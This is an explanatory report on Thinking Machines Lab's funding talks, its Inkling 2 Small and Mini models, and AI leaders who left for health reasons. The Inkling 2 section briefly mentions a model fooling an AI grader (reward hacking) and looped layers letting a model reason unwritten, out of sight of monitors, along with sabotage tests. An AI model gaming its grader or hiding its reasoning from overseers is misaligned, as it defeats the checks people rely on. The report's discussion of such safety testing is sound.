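The figures came from Andreessen Horowitz, which had described the talks to its own investors. The firm had good access to the company because it led the seed round. It also had a reason to sound optimistic, since a higher valuation makes its stake look more valuable. But misleading its investors would be risky, so the figures are probably close to what Thinking Machines was discussing.

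PYMNTS reports that the company's annualized revenue, meaning its recent sales projected over a full year, was at least a few hundred million dollars. If it was $300 million, investors were considering a price of more than 130 times that amount. That price must have been based mainly on what they expected the company to become.

By November the reported fundraising target was $5 billion. Realiteti's *Mira Murati drejt një tjetër suksesi* (2026), an Albanian news report of November 9, described the company as close to securing the money at a valuation of $40 billion. As of early December, neither the company nor its investors appear to have announced that the round has closed, so the valuation is still under negotiation.

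| Date | Amount | Valuation | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| July 2025 | $2 billion | $10 billion pre-money, $12 billion post-money | Closed |
| Late 2025 | Up to $5 billion | At least $50 billion | No round announced at this price |
| March 2026 | Undisclosed investment by Nvidia | Undisclosed | Announced |
| September 2026 | $5 billion to $6 billion | At least $40 billion pre-money | In talks |
| November 2026 | $5 billion | $40 billion | Reportedly close, not announced |

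The company sought a lower valuation in September than in late 2025, but how much lower is unclear. The drop was about 20% if the $50 billion sought in late 2025 was a pre-money valuation. If that figure included $5 billion of new money, the pre-money valuation was $45 billion and the drop was only about 11%. Sources also gave both the September and late 2025 valuations as minimums.

### Inkling 2

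On November 5 the company released Inkling 2 Small, the first model of a second generation. It has 594 billion parameters, 17 billion of them active, and is more than twice the size of Inkling-Small. Thinking Machines Lab's *Introducing Inkling 2 Small* (2026) credits the improvement to changes at every step of training, including reinforcement learning on hundreds of thousands of long coding tasks. In many of these tasks, an AI grader judged the model's approach as well as whether its code passed the tests. That should make reward hacking harder, though a model may learn to fool the grader.

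Artificial Analysis' *Thinking Machines Inkling 2 Small* (2026) gave the model 31 on its Intelligence Index. This score can't be compared directly with the first Inkling's 41, which came from an earlier, much easier version of the index. Inkling-Small scored 40 on that version and 13 on the new one, so the 18-point gain that Artificial Analysis reports is over Inkling-Small, not the first Inkling.

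It compared the new model with the first Inkling on two creative tests. Inkling 2 Small gained 438 Elo points at building interactive 3D scenes and 553 at making videos with code. On the usual Elo scale, gains that large mean judges would prefer its work more than nine times out of ten. These tests cover a narrow range of skills. The overall gain is probably a little under 18 points, since the first Inkling and Inkling-Small were only a point apart on the old index, and Inkling was better at the agentic tasks on which the new model improved most.

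Some of the gain comes from longer reasoning. Inkling 2 Small writes about four times as many tokens per task as Inkling-Small, and each task costs $1.18, up from $0.20. But Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash costs $7.77 a task for the same score, so Inkling 2 Small is still cheap for its ability. On factual questions, the rate at which the model makes things up fell from 61% to 27%, mainly because it declined to answer more often. The share it got right rose only from 32% to 34%.

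The company first offered the model through Tinker and planned to publish the weights a week later, after outside testers had looked for dangerous behavior. The delay would let the company fix or withhold the model if it failed the tests, but would not stop users from removing the safeguards later. Artificial Analysis said the model would be the highest-scoring open-weight model from outside China once the company released its weights.

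Inkling 2 Mini followed on November 20 with open weights. It has about 26 billion parameters and needs about 20 gigabytes of memory, so it runs on a good laptop. According to Thinking Machines Lab's *Introducing Inkling 2 Mini* (2026), the company's researchers took it on a flight, where it built a playable flight simulator without an internet connection.

A language model normally passes each token through each of its layers once. Inkling 2 Mini has 24 layers and runs 12 of them three times, so each token goes through 48 steps of processing with only 24 layers to store. The company found that repeating layers improves reasoning but does not help the model remember more facts, which depends mainly on the number of parameters.

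The company says looping lets Inkling 2 Mini reach answers with fewer tokens. Artificial Analysis' *Thinking Machines has released Inkling 2 Mini, an open weights looped transformer* (2026) found that it used about 38% more tokens than Qwen3.8 27B, an Alibaba model of similar size with the same index score of 20. Both can be true if Inkling 2 Mini would have used even more tokens without looping. It still needed far less computation than Qwen and cost about a sixth as much per task. OpenAI's closed GPT-6 Luna scores higher, at 28, and costs less, at $0.15 a task, so the main reasons to choose Inkling 2 Mini are control and privacy.

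Looping could also make a model harder to supervise, because the model does more of its reasoning without writing it down. OpenAI's chief scientist had warned in September about losing the ability to catch misbehavior by reading a model's reasoning. Thinking Machines Lab tested the effect on a research version of its model. With three passes instead of one, the model could handle tasks that would take a person 37 seconds, up from 16, without written reasoning. Its written reasoning became shorter but stayed readable, and it was no more prone to sabotage in tests. These results are reassuring for a small model, but a much larger one could do far more reasoning without writing it down.

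| Model | Released | Parameters (active) | Intelligence Index, old version | Intelligence Index, new version |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inkling | July 15, 2026 | 975 billion (41 billion) | 41 | No score found |
| Inkling-Small | July 30, 2026 | 276 billion (12 billion) | 40 | 13 |
| Inkling 2 Small | November 5, 2026 | 594 billion (17 billion) | Not tested | 31 |
| Inkling 2 Mini | November 20, 2026 | 26 billion (5.4 billion, counting repeated passes) | Not tested | 20 |

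### The cost of losing Weng

The company released a much better model 100 days after Weng left, and another model two weeks after that. Axios had reported at the launch of Inkling that the company was already training more powerful successors, so Weng may have contributed to the second generation as well as the first. The November releases are therefore only weak evidence of how the company does without her.

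They also don't show how the company would have done if she had stayed. Rival models improved over the same months, and a company can progress quickly but still more slowly than it otherwise would have. Outsiders don't know which projects she led, so they can't check those for delays. A before-and-after comparison would be unreliable too, because she had already taken sick leave during the work on Inkling.

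The talks with investors are a little more informative. Investors knew in September that she had left and still discussed a valuation of at least $40 billion, so they can't have thought losing her was close to fatal. Andreessen Horowitz, which knew the company well, was telling its own investors about the price. Nvidia's willingness to pay is weaker evidence because it also expects to sell the company many chips.

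The fall from $50 billion doesn't show how Weng's departure affected the company's valuation, because Zoph and Metz also left between the two sets of talks, and the company released Inkling and increased its revenue. Isolating the effect of her exit would require knowing what investors were offering just before and just after July 27, and no such figures are public.

Safety was Weng's main field at OpenAI, so her absence might affect that area more than benchmark scores would show. The company has continued its safety work, arranging outside testing for Inkling 2 Small and publishing its experiments on supervising looped models. The thin documentation that Willison criticized dates from before Weng left.

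A cofounder's work on hiring and strategy can take a year or more to show results. The first models the company plans and trains entirely without Weng will probably come in 2027, when it expects to have the Vera Rubin systems. By then it will have far more computing power, which could easily hide whatever it lost when she left.

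## Other AI leaders who stepped back for health reasons in 2026

The Next Web wrote that Weng's exit "fits a pattern" and compared her with Fidji Simo of OpenAI and Greg Yang of xAI, Elon Musk's AI company. Business Insider made the same comparison, according to IT之家's summary. Neither seems to mention Hieu Pham, a researcher who left OpenAI in February 2026. His case is closer to Weng's than Simo's or Yang's is because, like Weng, he blamed the work itself.

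### Fidji Simo

Simo, who announced OpenAI's hiring of Zoph and Metz in January, joined the company in 2025 after running the grocery delivery firm Instacart. OpenAI later made her "CEO of AGI deployment" (AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is AI that can do most intellectual work as well as people). According to Hinchliffe's *Fidji Simo steps back from OpenAI* (2026), she oversaw more than half of the company's workforce.

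Simo has postural orthostatic tachycardia syndrome (POTS), a disorder of the part of the nervous system that controls heart rate and blood pressure. Patients' hearts race when they stand up, and many have dizziness, fainting and fatigue. Reuters' *OpenAI's AGI deployment chief Fidji Simo to step down after medical leave* (2026) notes that she made her diagnosis public on LinkedIn in 2025. By then she had been ill for about six years. She had founded the Metrodora Institute in 2021 to improve care for people with related disorders, according to Fortune (2026). Her work at OpenAI therefore can't have caused the illness, and Hinchliffe reports that she relapsed before she started there.

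In early April 2026, Simo told staff that she was taking several weeks of medical leave. Axios' *OpenAI reshuffles as top execs step back for health reasons* quotes her memo, in which she said she had postponed medical tests and new therapies for her entire time at OpenAI to "not miss a single day of work" and had "pushed a little too far". The leave lasted three months, and on July 9 she announced that she would become a part-time adviser instead of returning full-time.

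In her July statement, Simo thanked Altman and the board for their support and blamed her own reluctance to stop, not OpenAI, according to TheWrap's *OpenAI’s Fidji Simo Steps Down While Battling Chronic Illness*. She wrote that she had "failed to make" the same decision many times before. Two years after she fell ill, Facebook, then her employer, offered her a year of medical leave, and she refused at once. That was around 2021, before ChatGPT existed, so the AI race can't explain why she first put work ahead of her health.

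Hinchliffe instead argues that researchers have neglected illnesses that mostly affect women, and that women are reluctant to take long leave because they are so rarely offered top jobs. She mentions Kate Rouch, OpenAI's chief marketing officer, who stepped down in April after treatment for breast cancer. Hinchliffe's argument fits Simo's refusal at Facebook better than an explanation based on the AI race, but it doesn't apply to Yang or Pham, who are men.

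In August, Simo described herself as "physically the worst I've ever been". *Former OpenAI exec Fidji Simo discusses her battle with POTS* (Forlini, 2026) reports that she was focusing on recovery and medical appointments while still advising OpenAI. She was also working on ChronicleBio, a company she cofounded to find treatments for chronic illnesses. It uses AI to help analyze patients' blood and distinguish people who have the same symptoms but different underlying biology. As of early December, Simo does not appear to have returned to a full-time job.

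### Greg Yang

Yang was a researcher at Microsoft for nearly six years before he helped found xAI in 2023. On January 20, 2026, he wrote on X that he had Lyme disease, a bacterial infection usually caught from ticks, and was becoming an informal adviser to the company.

He had been ill in early 2025, and weeks after he thought he had recovered, he noticed that he still lacked energy. His fatigue worsened over the following months. Exercise or certain foods left him exhausted for days, according to Business Insider's *xAI cofounder is taking a step back*, and during one week he slept 12 hours a day without recovering. His doctor diagnosed Lyme disease after several rounds of tests.

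Yang linked the illness to his work, writing that he had probably caught Lyme disease long before, but that the symptoms weren't noticeable until he "pushed myself hard building xAI and weakened my immune system". Bloomberg's *xAI Co-Founder Yang Leaves Musk’s Startup After Lyme Diagnosis* (2026) quotes the same passage. The Next Web and IT之家 omit it, although it supports their argument better than the diagnosis they mention. The link is Yang's own theory, and neither report indicates whether his doctor agreed.

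He joked that he would "go founder mode on my health", using a Silicon Valley term for founders who run every detail of their companies themselves, and said he hoped to push himself "even harder" once he recovered. No later change in his position seems to have become public.

### Hieu Pham

Pham was a member of technical staff at OpenAI, a title the company gives to ordinary researchers and engineers, so he was not a leader as the others were. NDTV's *OpenAI Employee Quits Due To "Scary" And "Dangerous" Mental Health Toll* says he worked there for a little over seven months. He had joined xAI in August 2024 and worked on its Grok 3 model before moving to OpenAI.

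Pham Hy Hieu announced his exit from OpenAI on X on February 26, 2026, according to Chau Anh's *Vietnamese AI researcher leaves OpenAI due to 'burnout', returns to home country* (2026). He said he was proud of what he had built at the two companies, but "the intensive work came with a price". Tuoi Tre News' *Vietnamese AI researcher Pham Hy Hieu leaves OpenAI citing burnout* (2026) quotes him as saying that he was "burnt out". He wrote that he used to scoff at talk of deteriorating mental health but now found it "real, miserable, scary, and dangerous". He planned to take a break from frontier AI labs and get treatment in Vietnam.

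Pham had described xAI's pace much more positively a year earlier. Bao Lam (2025), in *Working on Elon Musk’s ‘smartest AI on Earth’*, reports that the company gave him tasks before his official start date. After the launch of Grok 3, Pham wrote of "months of sacrifices" by the families of xAI's staff, who had seen little of their relatives, but said that those months had given him immense value. People can evidently praise a schedule that they later decide was harming them, so cheerful accounts from current staff are weak evidence that the hours are harmless.

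By September Pham was back in Vietnam and joining the bank Techcombank, according to Lecourrier.vn's *De la Silicon Valley à Techcombank* (2026). Weng, by contrast, had a job at another leading AI laboratory within a day.

### What each person blamed

Weng and Pham directly blamed their work for their health problems. Simo and Yang stepped back because of diagnosed illnesses, but both said work had made their health worse.

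| Person | Reason given for stepping back | What they said about work | Last reported position |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lilian Weng | Ill more often than ever before; no diagnosis named | Stress and workload were more than her health could sustain | Hired by OpenAI to lead an internal research team |
| Hieu Pham | Burnout and worsening mental health | The intensive work "came with a price" | Joining Techcombank in Vietnam |
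| Greg Yang | Lyme disease | Pushing himself at xAI brought out the symptoms | Informal adviser to xAI |
| Fidji Simo | Relapse of POTS | She postponed tests and treatment in order to keep working | Part-time adviser to OpenAI; working on ChronicleBio |

These problems call for different remedies. A cofounder worn down by responsibility may only need a job with clearer limits. Simo needed time off for treatment, and her account suggests that her employers would have let her take it. Shorter hours might have helped Yang, but he would still have needed treatment for the infection.

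### Is there a pattern?

The press is right that several prominent people at AI companies have said that work harmed their health. All four people in the table said something of the kind. But Business Insider's suggestion that the AI race is harming the health of the people building AI seems to go further, implying that they fall ill, or leave because of illness, more often than they otherwise would.

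Showing that AI is harder on its leaders than other industries would require comparing the rates at which leaders leave for health reasons. Suppose that rate is 1% a year in every industry. If the leading AI companies have 500 cofounders and senior executives between them, we would expect five such exits a year even if AI were no harder on people than banking or retail. If they have only 100, we would expect one, and three between January and July would look high. Nobody seems to have published either the number of AI leaders or a comparable rate for other industries.

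Reporters also chose the cases after they happened, mostly from people who had posted about their health on X. Many people keep an illness private, so the true number of AI leaders who stepped back for health reasons may be higher. But AI companies get so much coverage that a leader stepping back over health is more likely to make the news there than at an insurance company.

Most of the founders who left these companies did not cite health. Half of xAI's founding team had left by February 2026, according to Fortune (2026). Yang seems to be the only one of them who cited illness. Weng was the only one of the four departed cofounders of Thinking Machines Lab to do so. Axios used her exit as an example of a different trend, founders who give up too easily, and one departure can't be strong evidence for both trends.

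The Next Web adds that the leaders who step back are usually one level below the chief executive, and that chief executives mostly stay. This pattern means less than it seems to, because there are many more people at the level below. If there are ten of them for every chief executive and all are equally likely to fall ill, three health exits would all come from the lower level about 75% of the time. Tom Siebel, the founder of the software company C3.ai, is also a counterexample. He stepped down as chief executive in 2025 because an autoimmune disease had affected his sight, according to IT之家. He returned in May 2026 and called the company's results during his absence unacceptable.

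### Working hours at AI companies

The Next Web says that some AI teams in Silicon Valley work a "996" schedule, from 9am to 9pm, six days a week, or 72 hours including breaks. It does not name the teams or give a source. The term comes from Chinese technology companies, and China's highest court declared the practice illegal in 2021.

The Pragmatic Engineer, a software industry newsletter, quotes a message that the AI coding company Cognition sent to people who had joined when it bought its rival Windsurf: "Many of us literally live where we work." Cognition added that this was not for everyone. Lovable, which makes a tool for building apps, advertised jobs with "long hours, high pace". Replit's chief executive posted photos of his team in the office at midnight, and an engineer at xAI described colleagues "grinding in the office day and night".

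The newsletter describes these companies as mandating grueling hours. The better evidence for this is Cognition's message and Lovable's job advertisements, in which the companies told people what to expect. A photo of one late night doesn't establish what a company requires, and founders have reasons to advertise how hard their staff work, since it may impress investors and attract the recruits they want.

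Briefly's *12-hour days, no weekends* reprints parts of a feature on San Francisco's AI startups. It describes people who spent at least 12 hours a day in the office, six days a week, and a founder who had not taken a weekend off in more than six months. At one startup, the founders worked from 9am until as late as 3am in the apartment where they lived. These are individual stories, and a reporter looking for overwork will naturally find the worst cases.

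Some people in the industry object to such hours. In Fortune (2025), the founder Andrew Filev called the habit "panic" rather than passion and argued that founders who work this way burn out before their businesses have time to succeed. He accepted that some companies need intense work but wanted them to be honest about it when hiring.

People at some AI companies work very long hours, but nobody appears to have measured how common this is or whether the hours are longer than in investment banking or at startups in general. None of the four people in the table has said publicly how many hours they worked.

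### Research on overwork, stress and illness

In 2021, the World Health Organization and the International Labour Organization published the best-known estimates of the harm from long working hours. Their researchers pooled studies that had followed workers over time. People who worked at least 55 hours a week had a 35% higher risk of stroke than people who worked 35 to 40 hours, and a 17% higher risk of dying from ischemic heart disease, in which narrowed arteries reduce blood flow to the heart. The researchers combined these risks with surveys of working hours to estimate that 488 million people worked at least 55 hours a week in 2016, and that about 745,000 people died that year as a result of such hours.

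A 996 schedule is well above the 55-hour threshold. But these studies were observational, so some of the difference may come from income, smoking or the kind of job. Most of the estimated deaths were among people aged 60 to 79, and nobody in the table reported a stroke or heart disease.

*Long working hours and risk of 50 health conditions and mortality outcomes* (Ervasti et al., 2021) covered more illnesses, using data on workers in four European countries. In its main analysis, the risk of serious infection was more than a third higher for people who worked at least 55 hours a week than for people with ordinary hours. Most of the 50 outcomes showed little or no difference. For mental health, Virtanen and colleagues pooled 28 studies in 2018 and found that long hours raised the odds of later depressive symptoms by 14%, but the link was strongest in Asia and absent in North America.

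Research on stress may be more relevant to Weng's account than research on working hours. In *Psychological Stress and Susceptibility to the Common Cold* (1991), Cohen, Tyrrell and Smith used questionnaires to ask healthy volunteers about stressful events in the past year, whether they felt able to cope and how bad their mood was. The researchers then gave 394 volunteers nose drops containing one of five respiratory viruses, gave 26 others salt water, and quarantined everyone to see who fell ill. About 74% of the least stressed volunteers became infected, compared with about 90% of the most stressed, and the share who developed a cold rose from about 27% to 47%.

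Because the researchers delivered the virus themselves, the result can't be due to stressed people meeting more germs. They also checked for differences in smoking, sleep, diet and existing antibodies, and these did not explain it. But they measured stress without causing it, so some other difference between stressed and relaxed people could still be responsible.

In 1998 Cohen and colleagues repeated the experiment with 276 volunteers and longer interviews. Severe stress that had lasted at least a month made colds more likely, while shorter episodes did not. Most of the effect came from unemployment, underemployment and long-running conflicts with family or friends, so although the finding seems to fit Weng's "consistent stress", it provides little evidence about having too much work. Overwork could also make colds more likely by reducing sleep. In a study published in 2015, Prather and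 colleagues tracked the sleep of 164 volunteers for a week before exposing them to a cold virus. The odds of catching a cold were more than four times as high for those who slept less than six hours a night as for those who slept more than seven.

These findings are about groups and can't show why any one person fell ill. In the 1991 experiment, 47% of highly stressed volunteers developed a cold, compared with 27% of those with little stress. Even if stress caused the whole difference, more than half of the highly stressed volunteers who caught a cold would have caught one anyway, and nobody could say which ones. Weng did not name her illness, so studies of colds and other infections may not apply to her. She knows far more about her own health than outsiders do, so her statement that the stress and workload were too much for her health is better evidence about her case than these studies.
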